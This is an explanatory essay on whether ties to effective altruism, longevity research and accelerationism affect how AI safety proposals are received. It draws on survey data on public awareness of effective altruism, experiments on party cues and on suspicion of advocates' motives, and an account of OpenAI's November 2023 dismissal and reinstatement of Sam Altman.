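# How Effective Altruism, Longevity Research and Accelerationism Affect the Reception of AI Safety Policy

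## Reputational spillover and the three movements

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control. Its advocates propose laws, testing standards, treaties and rules for companies, and must persuade legislators, officials, journalists and voters, most of whom lack a technical background. These audiences often consider who is making a proposal. Many AI safety advocates have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some have ties to longevity research, which aims to slow, stop or reverse ageing, and a few to accelerationism, whose followers want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Reputational spillover occurs when people's opinion of one group changes how they judge another group or proposal linked to it, for better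 or worse.

### The movements and their ties to AI safety

AI safety covers concerns ranging from AI-assisted cyberattacks to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Critics often call people who think AI may well destroy humanity "doomers". Much of the field's philanthropic money comes from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and is expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

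Effective altruism (EA) began among philosophers in Oxford. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The standard example is a charity that hands out malaria nets. AI became a major cause later, and many adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. EA money also went to AI companies. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) says that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA figure who now works at the company.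 Neither she nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist.

The share of EA funding that goes to AI safety depends on which funders and years are counted. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health had for many years received much more than AI, and that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". Jacob Davis reported in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that, of the roughly $840 million Coefficient granted in 2025, nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. They may both be right, since Robinson was describing the whole movement over many years and Davis one funder in one year. But if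 Coefficient does spend over $1 billion on AI in 2026, Robinson's position will be harder to defend.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It provides one of the arguments that led effective altruists from working on malaria to working on AI. The argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, and extinction would prevent all of those lives, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction could do more good than most other good deeds. Many people reach the same conclusion about AI without relying on the premise about distant generations. Anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years, as some of Coefficient's grantmakers do, can worry about it for the sake of people already alive.

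Longevity research has weaker ties to AI safety, and they are mostly intellectual. In 2005, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a parable in favour of defeating ageing. Nine years later he published *Superintelligence*, the bestseller that brought AI extinction risk to a wide readership. *Superintelligence* also partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. But people who hope AI will cure ageing have a reason to want it soon, so longevity advocates may be on either side of the debate about slowing AI development. Some critics group longevity, EA, longtermism and several other schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL.

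Accelerationists mostly oppose AI safety. Their online movement is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on EA's name. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". But both camps believe AI is about to change almost everything, and they often work in the same industry, so some critics conflate them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that EA has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Davis makes the related charge that several lines of safety research have improved AI models' performance more than their safety.

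Effective altruism (EA) has critics on both the right and the left. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations pushing for tougher regulation. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

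### The collapse of FTX

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 damaged EA's reputation more than any other event, though it had nothing to do with AI. FTX collapsed when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and the company could not pay. Billions of dollars of those deposits had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then the public face of EA, and MacAskill had mentored him since they had lunch in 2012. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the collapse.

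EA grew steadily until 2022, then had several difficult years. Robinson says "We're on an up right now", and points to attendance at a New York conference in October 2026. But the episode still comes up. Davis's article opens with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive and a convicted fraudster, whom the EA fundraising body Manifund recently hired.

When FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation stopped funding work on AI risk. Losing a grant hurts a research group whatever its reputation. Spillover in the strict sense would be any extra distrust of AI safety that legislators or reporters felt because of the crypto fraud, and the damage to EA's own reputation does not establish that they felt any.

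### How an association can act

A busy legislator may never read a bill, and can judge it by its backers instead. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) reports the classic experiment on this kind of shortcut. Cohen gave 79 strongly partisan students what looked like a newspaper report about a welfare proposal. Half read about a lavish programme, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and college tuition. The others read about a harsh one, with $250 a month, no food stamps and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Cohen also varied whether the plan was described as having the support of 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse.

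Party endorsement affected the students' ratings of the plan far more than its content did. On a seven-point scale, liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives averaged 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. Whether the programme was lavish or harsh had no measurable effect on either group's ratings. When asked what had shaped their opinions, the students ranked the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government highest, and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes lowest.

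This was a small sample of committed partisans, and later work has narrowed the finding. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. The participants were American adults, and the strength of the effect varied by issue, according to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026).

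Applying Cohen's work on political parties to EA is also a stretch. Cohen expected group cues to work when the proposal is ambiguous and the group matters to the issue. AI bills are ambiguous enough for most readers, but a cue only works on people who recognise it. Surveys suggest that many voters have never heard of effective altruism, so they cannot hold it against a bill. If EA works as a cue, the effect should appear first among insiders who know of it, such as congressional aides who follow technology policy.

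An association can also give people a reason to doubt an advocate's motives. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 students unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by a sentence attacking the research or the researcher. Pointing out a flaw in the study lowered agreement by 0.63 points on a six-point scale, and saying that the scientist had a financial conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59, which is statistically the same. Calling the scientist sloppy, or saying that his degree came from a poor university, had almost no effect. A repeat with 199 adults found the same pattern, with the conflict of interest lowering agreement by 0.83 points.

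If that carries over to politics, mocking effective altruists as eccentrics should do less harm than claiming that somebody is paying for their opinions. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) tested a similar idea. Americans who learned that their own party backed a policy became about 8 percentage points more favourable to it. When the article added that lobbyists and donors had influenced the party, the gain fell by roughly half, and it made little difference whether the donors were traditional allies of the party. In the experiment that asked about consequences, people who read the claim of influence expected nearly the same good results from the policy as those who had not, but were less willing to support it. A fourth experiment, in September 2020, found no significant reduction (12 points without the claim, 10 with it), so the effect is probably real but inconsistent.

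AI safety faces this sort of suspicion from both sides. Opponents of regulation can point to the grants, while critics of AI companies can point to the safety advocates who founded or joined them and suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules for its own benefit. Insiders have also noticed the ties to AI companies. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, which Transformer cites, the researcher Daniel Filan said that if people worried about the climate had started the three largest oil firms, an observer might suspect that their plan had gone wrong.

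People also lump distinct groups together and blame them all for what one did. *Once bitten, twice shy* (Chou, Hsu and Myung, 2022) reports six studies of what happens after someone sees an organisation or person betray another's trust. Participants became less willing to trust a newcomer who had played no part in the betrayal, but only if the newcomer shared a group label with the offender. The effect appeared in economic games and in real decisions about giving to charity. The betrayals were recent, though, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain in a legislator voting years after FTX.

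If Chou and colleagues are right, a lot depends on who gets the label, and people dispute who should. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) renames the rationalist community, an older online circle interested in reasoning and AI, "the EA formation". *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) says that "Anthropic is basically an EA organization" and mentions Bankman-Fried a few lines later. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) objects that the public judges EA by its loudest minority, and that many members, including some in AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. Grouping people under one label also matters for radical flank effects, in which a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates.

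Besides affecting what outsiders think, association with a movement can bring money, expertise and access. EA channelled a lot of early money and talent into AI safety research, and for years people in the field preferred to work through long technical posts and private meetings with the people who draft policy. Coefficient's staff say part of their job is to help create organisations that ought to exist. They recently approved $160 million for one of these, an alignment research group called Resolution, and they have hired someone to lead their AI policy work in Washington. But the same money and access also create suspicion. A larger grant buys more expertise but makes a story about hidden funders more compelling, and private meetings can get a clause into a bill but look bad when a reporter finds out about them.

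### Four outcomes and two counterfactual questions

Suppose that an EA-funded group drafts a bill requiring outside tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. There are four outcomes on which the association could have an effect:

- Whether the proposal reaches the agenda. The group's money pays for lawyers to write the bill and for staff to find a sponsor, so the tie probably helps.
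- How people describe it. Newspapers may call it a "doomer bill" or a modest testing requirement.
- Who supports it. A senator who likes the text may keep away because of the backers, while a labour union signs on without caring about them.
- Whether a legislature, agency or company adopts it.

A bill might get hostile press coverage and pass, or get friendly coverage and die in a budget deal. How a bill is described is by far the easiest thing to document, because insults leave a written trail, but a hostile headline does not by itself show that the bill lost votes. Showing that association with effective altruism lost a bill votes requires evidence closer to the decision, such as a legislator who changed position and gave the association as the reason, or an experiment in which people read the same proposal with and without the movement's name on it.

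Even if the EA connection had a real effect on one outcome, opponents might have opposed the proposal anyway. The Trump administration argues that the safety outlook linked to EA would put the United States behind China, and Nolan and Forlini add the fear that a slowdown would hurt a stock market buoyed by AI shares. Both reasons would apply even if EA had never existed. An opponent with such reasons may decide first and then use the EA connection as a convenient argument, in which case the attack on EA is a result of the opposition. Useful evidence includes the positions opponents took before they learned of the link and how they treated similar proposals from people with no EA ties.

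The other question is whether the proposal would have existed without the movement's support. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at the New York conference, thinks that without EA's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". This is a strong claim, and it is a supporter's guess. Voters worry about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks independently of EA, and other donors might have stepped in. The case that EA's support was necessary is stronger for particular organisations, since a founding grant as large as Resolution's would have been hard to replace.

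The answer to the second question can reverse a conclusion based on the first. Suppose the testing bill has a 30% chance of passing with neutral backers and a 20% chance with EA's name attached. The association seems to have lowered its chances by ten percentage points. But if no neutral backer would have paid to draft it, the alternative was no bill, and the association has raised its chance of passing from zero to 20%.

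## What the public knows about effective altruism

Very few Americans know what effective altruism (EA) is. The best evidence comes from Pulse, a repeated survey of American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders. Its second wave surveyed about 5,600 people from February to April 2025, and the researchers adjusted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. About 12% of adults said they had heard of EA, but only 1–2% could show that they had.

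### Claimed and real awareness

In *Wave 2 of Pulse*, Jamie E and Moss (2025) first asked respondents to pick the terms they had heard of from a list. 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up, while only 5% picked "Longtermism". Jamie E and Moss think many people recognise the separate words in a phrase and assume that they know the phrase. People can easily make the same mistake with "effective altruism".

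Subtracting 8 from 12 would give a real awareness of 4% only if people mistakenly claimed to recognize both phrases equally often. As a better check, the researchers asked everyone who picked EA whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and asked those who said yes to explain it in their own words. Between 1% and 2% of adults met the "permissive" standard, which required an answer that alluded to some of EA's core ideas. Fewer than 1% met the "stringent" standard, which required an unmistakable reference to a core idea, such as doing the most good through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet did not count. The check probably misses a few people who know the movement but didn't bother to describe it, though they are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

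Polls without such a check give much higher figures. In YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022), a poll of 1,000 adult citizens from the month FTX collapsed, 28% said they were familiar with EA. YouGov later put the figure at 22%. Rethink Priorities replied in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* that this was "exceptionally unlikely to be true". In its own October 2023 survey, about 16% of adults claimed to be aware of EA, but the estimate fell to 3% after checks and to about 1% after stricter ones.

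The collapse of FTX did not make EA famous either. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, seven months before the collapse, in which 19% claimed to have heard of EA and 2.6% passed the strictest checks. There is no sign of a jump in awareness since then, though small changes are hard to detect when the starting figure is so low, and the checks may have varied between surveys.

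The public knows Sam Bankman-Fried much better than it knows effective altruism. In the 2025 wave, 20% of adults claimed to have heard of him and 16% of FTX, against 4% for Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom scored 1–2%, about the same as a fictitious person. Most of these figures are unverified self-reports, so true awareness is probably lower. Still, opponents of an AI bill who wanted to use FTX against it would reach more voters by mentioning Bankman-Fried than effective altruism. Even that would work on fewer people each year, because awareness of both him and FTX had fallen by two or three percentage points since the previous summer.

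### Opinions of the movement

Among the few who knew of EA, 65–70% had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. People who had also heard of FTX rated EA lower than those who hadn't, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 under the stringent standard and 4.5 against 5.5 under the permissive one.

Some of that is probably damage from the scandal. In reply to a reader, Jamie E confirmed that most people with a negative view, on the permissive standard, had heard of FTX. But Jamie E warned against concluding that EA's admirers would turn against it if they learned about FTX. Some of the critics may have heard of EA only through news of the fraud, and so never had a good opinion of it.

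The number of people involved is also very small. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* report on the first wave covers 4,890 adults surveyed between July and September 2024. Nine of them mentioned FTX when they explained what EA was, and all nine disliked EA. They made up more than half of the respondents who were aware of EA and disliked it, so there were fewer than 18 such respondents in total. Percentages based on so few answers could change considerably in the next sample.

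At the end of the survey, respondents who had not heard of EA received a short description of the movement and its main causes, including risks from AI. In 2025, 57% of them responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to respond positively (67% compared with 50%) and less likely to respond negatively (4% compared with 10%).

This party gap appeared among people who had only just learned what EA was, so the description itself seems to appeal more to Democrats. In 2024, the positive share was higher in both parties, at 73% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans, and it then fell more among Republicans. All these interviews took place more than a year before the Trump administration's attacks on EA, which may have widened the gap.

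AI risk divided the parties less. In the 2024 wave, Republicans and Democrats rated it about equally important as a cause, whereas Democrats rated climate change 8.7 on average and Republicans 5.8. If that pattern holds, describing an AI bill as an effective altruist project could make it more partisan. The 2025 wave makes this slightly less clear. A companion report, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), found that Democrats agreed more than Republicans that AI poses a significant danger, with independents in between.

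### How much dislike could spill over

Multiplying the share of adults who know of EA by the share of those who dislike it gives the number who could hold it against a proposal on their own account:

- Low estimate: 1% aware × 20% negative = 0.2% of adults.
- High estimate: 2% aware × 28% negative = 0.56%, or about 0.6%.

In a poll of 1,000 people, that is between two and six respondents. If all of them would have supported an AI bill but switched sides on learning that effective altruists were behind it, support would fall by at most 0.6 percentage points. YouGov's margin of error for a poll of that size was 3.5 points. Some people would also move the other way. By the same calculation, between 0.7% and 1.4% of adults knew of EA and liked it.

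This limits direct spillover, in which voters react to a name they already know. Voters can also pick up a dislike second-hand. A Republican who has never heard of EA could follow trusted politicians, as Cohen's students did, and turn against a bill. A hostile thirty-second advertisement could also introduce people to EA and give them reasons to distrust it. Pulse could not have detected either effect in 2025.

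The limit also does not apply to legislators, their staff or journalists. A general survey includes too few of them to analyze separately, but they resemble the people who do know of EA. Awareness rose with income and education, peaked between the ages of 25 and 45, and was two to three times as high among men as among women. Graduates of a group of top-ranked universities were more likely to know of EA than other graduates. A young congressional aide with a degree from one of those universities is much more likely to have heard of it than the average voter, and a technology reporter may have interviewed its members. Scribner could fairly call EA an "obscure philosophy" in a headline even though the senior officials it was about were attacking EA by name.

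These few people have most of the influence over whether a bill survives. A committee chair who dislikes effective altruists can block a bill that most voters would support, and the chair's aide can advise against it before any voter hears of it. The 0.6% figure does not measure how often that happens.

The public's opinions about AI owed little to EA's reputation. In the 2025 wave, 2,818 people rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −3 to +3. The statement that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, one about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy averaged 1.4, and the accelerationist statement averaged −0.3. Rethink Priorities estimated that over two-thirds of adults would rate any of the risk statements above the accelerationist one. Concern was fairly mild, with 56% saying they worried about AI only a little or not at all, though *The Majority of Americans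 Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll with a much gloomier result. Safety advocates therefore had a more popular message than accelerationists. Almost none of the people who agreed with it had heard of EA, which had funded much of the work.

### Which names people like

People inside EA have argued for years over whether to present their work as EA, as longtermism, or simply as AI safety and pandemic prevention. Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies on the question, each asking people how much they liked or disliked something on a seven-point scale.

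In one study, researchers randomly showed about 1,400 American adults either a moderate or a more controversial wording for each of eight causes. The moderate wording for AI was "ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation", and the controversial one included the claim that AI "could threaten the extinction of humanity". Controversial wordings generally did worse. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds but negligible for climate change and pandemics. Because the wordings differed in several ways, it is hard to tell what people objected to.

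Another study randomly divided about 2,100 American adults into three roughly equal groups. One group saw only terms such as "effective altruism", another saw only descriptions of them, and the third saw both. Most terms did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, as one would expect if they did not know what the terms meant. "Longtermism", however, did badly in all three groups, and people chose it most often as their least favourite.

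Only the British study, of about 1,200 adults, compared "AI safety" directly with "effective altruism". Participants rated several names, each shown with its description. AI safety averaged 6.00 out of 7, level with pandemic preparedness and "global catastrophic risk reduction". Effective altruism scored slightly lower, about the same as "effective giving", which averaged 5.65. Longtermism averaged 4.75, and the researchers estimated that 78% of people would rate AI safety above it. Traders on the forecasting site Manifold had expected a different order, giving a 72% chance that effective giving would beat AI safety, and they were wrong on four of the six questions put to them.

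These results are a reason to call AI safety work "AI safety" and to leave longtermism out of leaflets, but they provide little evidence about reputational spillover. The studies measured how much people liked a term, not how they would judge a bill once they knew who had paid for it. British respondents also liked effective altruism quite well, only slightly less than AI safety. Everyone in the British study rated the names side by side, so they were probably comparing them, unlike a voter reading one news story. Rethink Priorities itself calls the studies pilots and advises against relying on them too heavily.

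Rethink Priorities has ties to EA. It ran an early awareness survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy paid for part of the framing studies, and its Pulse reports identify groups the EA community could reach. Such an organisation probably wouldn't exaggerate how obscure EA is, so the awareness figures are fairly reliable. The favourable ratings are less so, because people were responding to a friendly description written by Rethink Priorities staff. YouGov, which has no such ties, found broadly similar results in November 2022. After asking about Bankman-Fried and cryptocurrency scams, it gave people a one-sentence definition of EA, and 61% approved while 15% disapproved. That is twice the negative share in Pulse, though YouGov offered "not sure" where Pulse had a neutral option.

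### The missing experiment

There is little newer evidence. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave of Pulse for later in 2025 but does not appear to have published any results. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) cites an *Economist* article of 1 October 2026 for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it. Peter Singer helped launch the movement and is hardly neutral, but the claim is consistent with the earlier surveys. It does not show how many people are familiar with those tenets after a month of attacks from the White House.

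There also seems to be no published experiment that attributes the same AI proposal to different sponsors, though existing studies contain most of the elements needed for one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests how support for AI rules depends on their content, such as whether they prioritize people's safety or innovation and whether they are national or international. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave people the same policy message and randomly told them that an AI wrote it, that a human wrote it, or nothing about the author. It measured their support for the policy before and after reading the message. The missing experiment could use this design with sponsors in place of the authorship labels.

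Four groups would read the same short bill, such as one that requires outside tests of frontier models. The first group would see no sponsor, and the second would read that an engineers' association had drafted it. The third would read that an organisation funded by effective altruists had drafted it, and the fourth would read the same sentence plus a line explaining effective altruism. Robison's work on lobbyists and donors suggests that any named backer might make people suspicious, so the comparison with the engineers' association would isolate the effect of EA. After giving their opinion of the bill, people would explain in their own words what they knew about the sponsor, as in Pulse.

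The version without an explanation would be almost unworkable with the general public. If the name can lower support by no more than 0.6 points, the study would need over 100,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, assuming that about half of people support the bill to begin with. Detecting a five-point effect among people who have read the explanation would take only about 1,600 in each group. Congressional aides and technology reporters would be the most useful people to test, since many of them may already know the name, but it is hard to recruit enough of them. A study of a few hundred aides could detect only an effect of ten points or more.

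## OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

Nobody has run that experiment, so evidence about how insiders react to effective altruism has to come from real events. One such event began on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of the four directors who made the decision had ties to effective altruism. Altman was back within five days, and by then many people in the technology industry believed that effective altruists had tried to seize the company to slow AI down. The board had said it dismissed Altman because he had not been honest with it, and most of what has come out since supports that account.

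### The five days

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, benefits humanity. Donations could not pay for training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and left the nonprofit's board in charge of it. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* recounts that OpenAI's website advised investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation".

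By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had shrunk to six people. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which set up her research centre with a $55 million grant. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an EA charity that received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Sutskever and D'Angelo were not known as effective altruists.

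On the Friday, these four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman then quit. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily.

OpenAI's leaders then gave explanations that were hard to reconcile, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* described that Monday. Sutskever told employees at a staff meeting on Saturday that the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which some took to mean Altman had been moving too fast. Later that day the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with safety or money and came from "a breakdown in communication". On Sunday evening the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the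 streaming site Twitch, who also denied that the board had acted over "any specific disagreement on safety".

On Monday, Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $13 billion in OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned, and by mid-afternoon more than 95% had signed. Sutskever also signed, and testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

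The board could still legally dismiss anyone it chose, but if the staff had left for Microsoft, it would have had almost no company left to govern. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats for the time being, and the new board agreed to investigate what had happened.

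### How the dismissal became an "EA coup"

The directors barely defended themselves in public, so reporters had to rely on what they knew: two of the directors had EA ties, the company's charter was about safety, and a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried two weeks earlier. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023), published on Monday morning, began by comparing Altman's company with Bankman-Fried's. Roberts conceded that it was hard to know how much EA had contributed, but thought it "a safe bet" that the affair would make the movement less popular. The article quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, on what would follow "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", a condition that people could easily drop when repeating his remark. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.)

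More careful writers also inferred the directors' motives from their affiliations. Understanding AI described the grants and board seats and said they were not improper. It then assumed that all four directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. By Wednesday the story had reached the policy press. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023) reported that the board had clashed with Altman over safety and favoured slower development.

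At the end of the month, Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) reviewed several other theories about the dismissal, including a rumoured research breakthrough called Q*, which a number of sources soon discounted. It also described a quarrel over an academic paper Toner had co-written, which Altman reportedly thought too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its competitor Anthropic. However, the article treated the quarrel as a small version of a larger conflict between people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up.

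Lightcap and Shear had both ruled out a safety dispute before most of these articles appeared. Their denials had little effect, perhaps because neither man offered an equally interesting explanation. Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* called the safety story "a marketing boost" for the company because it made OpenAI's products seem both powerful and frightening. Accelerationists took the board's defeat as a victory over their main opponents.

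It is less clear whether anyone spread the story deliberately. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". This account is second-hand, and the quoted words do not mention EA. In the 2025 blog post *OpenAI #12*, TheZvi blames Altman's allies for a false narrative about "the EAs". But TheZvi shares many of the safety movement's fears and relies partly on anonymous sources, so the evidence about who shaped the coverage is weaker than the evidence about the dismissal itself.

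### What the later evidence shows

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the old board's statement of 17 November accurately described its reasons. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) quotes the summary's statement that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

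The summary did not say what Altman had done to lose the directors' trust. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, published a detailed account a year later. TheZvi lists the incidents in it, among them:

- Altman said that a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved one.
- Altman told Murati that the legal department had cleared a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. The company's top lawyer denied having said so.
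- Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. McCauley had said nothing of the kind.
- Altman did not tell the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he described as temporary and made for tax reasons.

Much of this information came from Murati. TheZvi thinks that the directors kept quiet in November 2023 largely to protect her as a source, and that they lost her support partly because they would not explain themselves even to her.

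Several of the people involved repeated their accounts under oath in spring 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused the organisation of abandoning its charitable mission. Toner said the dismissal had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a 2023 memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he had been thinking about the problem for about a year before the vote. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati answered "no" when asked whether Altman had told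 her the truth about the legal clearance for the new model.

Altman disputes all this. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported his testimony that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so the verdict does not settle why the board acted.

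The witnesses had their own interests. Directors who lost their seats want to look justified, Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Musk's lawyers had an incentive to present the testimony that hurt Altman most. But the witnesses' account matches what the board said on the first day, before it had a defeat to explain, and the findings of an investigation commissioned by a board that decided to keep Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people for *The New Yorker*, reached a similar view. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz says they found no single decisive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of smaller incidents.

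Safety still played a part in the dismissal. Two of the incidents on Hagey's list concern a safety review, and McCauley testified that she doubted the board's oversight at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher". Farrow and Marantz quote Sutskever as saying that Altman should not be the one with "his finger on the button". People who expect AI to become extremely dangerous will object more than others if a chief executive misleads them about a safety check. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with this if the directors objected to unreliable information about the product rather than to the product itself.

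Directors did not have to be effective altruists to object to Altman's conduct, according to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofits. Assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts, he said, a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. The vote is also hard to reconcile with an EA plot. Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so a majority required all four other directors, and Toner and McCauley could not remove Altman without Sutskever and D'Angelo. But Toner's and McCauley's votes were also necessary, and two friendlier directors in their seats might have settled for a warning.

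EA's bad reputation may have contributed to the crisis in another way. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2023 that OpenAI's leaders and staff had grown worried that the press was portraying them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before the dismissal, they discussed this in an online channel that included Sutskever, and a senior executive wrote that the company needed more independence, meaning distance from the movement. Altman was trying to remove Toner from the board at about the same time. TheZvi, who otherwise rejects the idea that the crisis was about EA, accepts that Altman's fear of EA helped motivate the attempt. If so, this is fairly direct reputational spillover, with executives treating a director as a liability partly because of her ties to the movement. But Toner had also just published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with a competitor, and many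 chief executives would have wanted to remove her for that alone.

### What happened to AI policy

Commentators quickly declared that the safety movement had lost. Platformer wrote that "AI safety folks have been made to look like laughingstocks". The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, argued that an attempt to slow AI down would speed it up instead and might matter more than six months of government forums on AI. These predictions were about the industry as much as the law, and the outcomes differed between the two.

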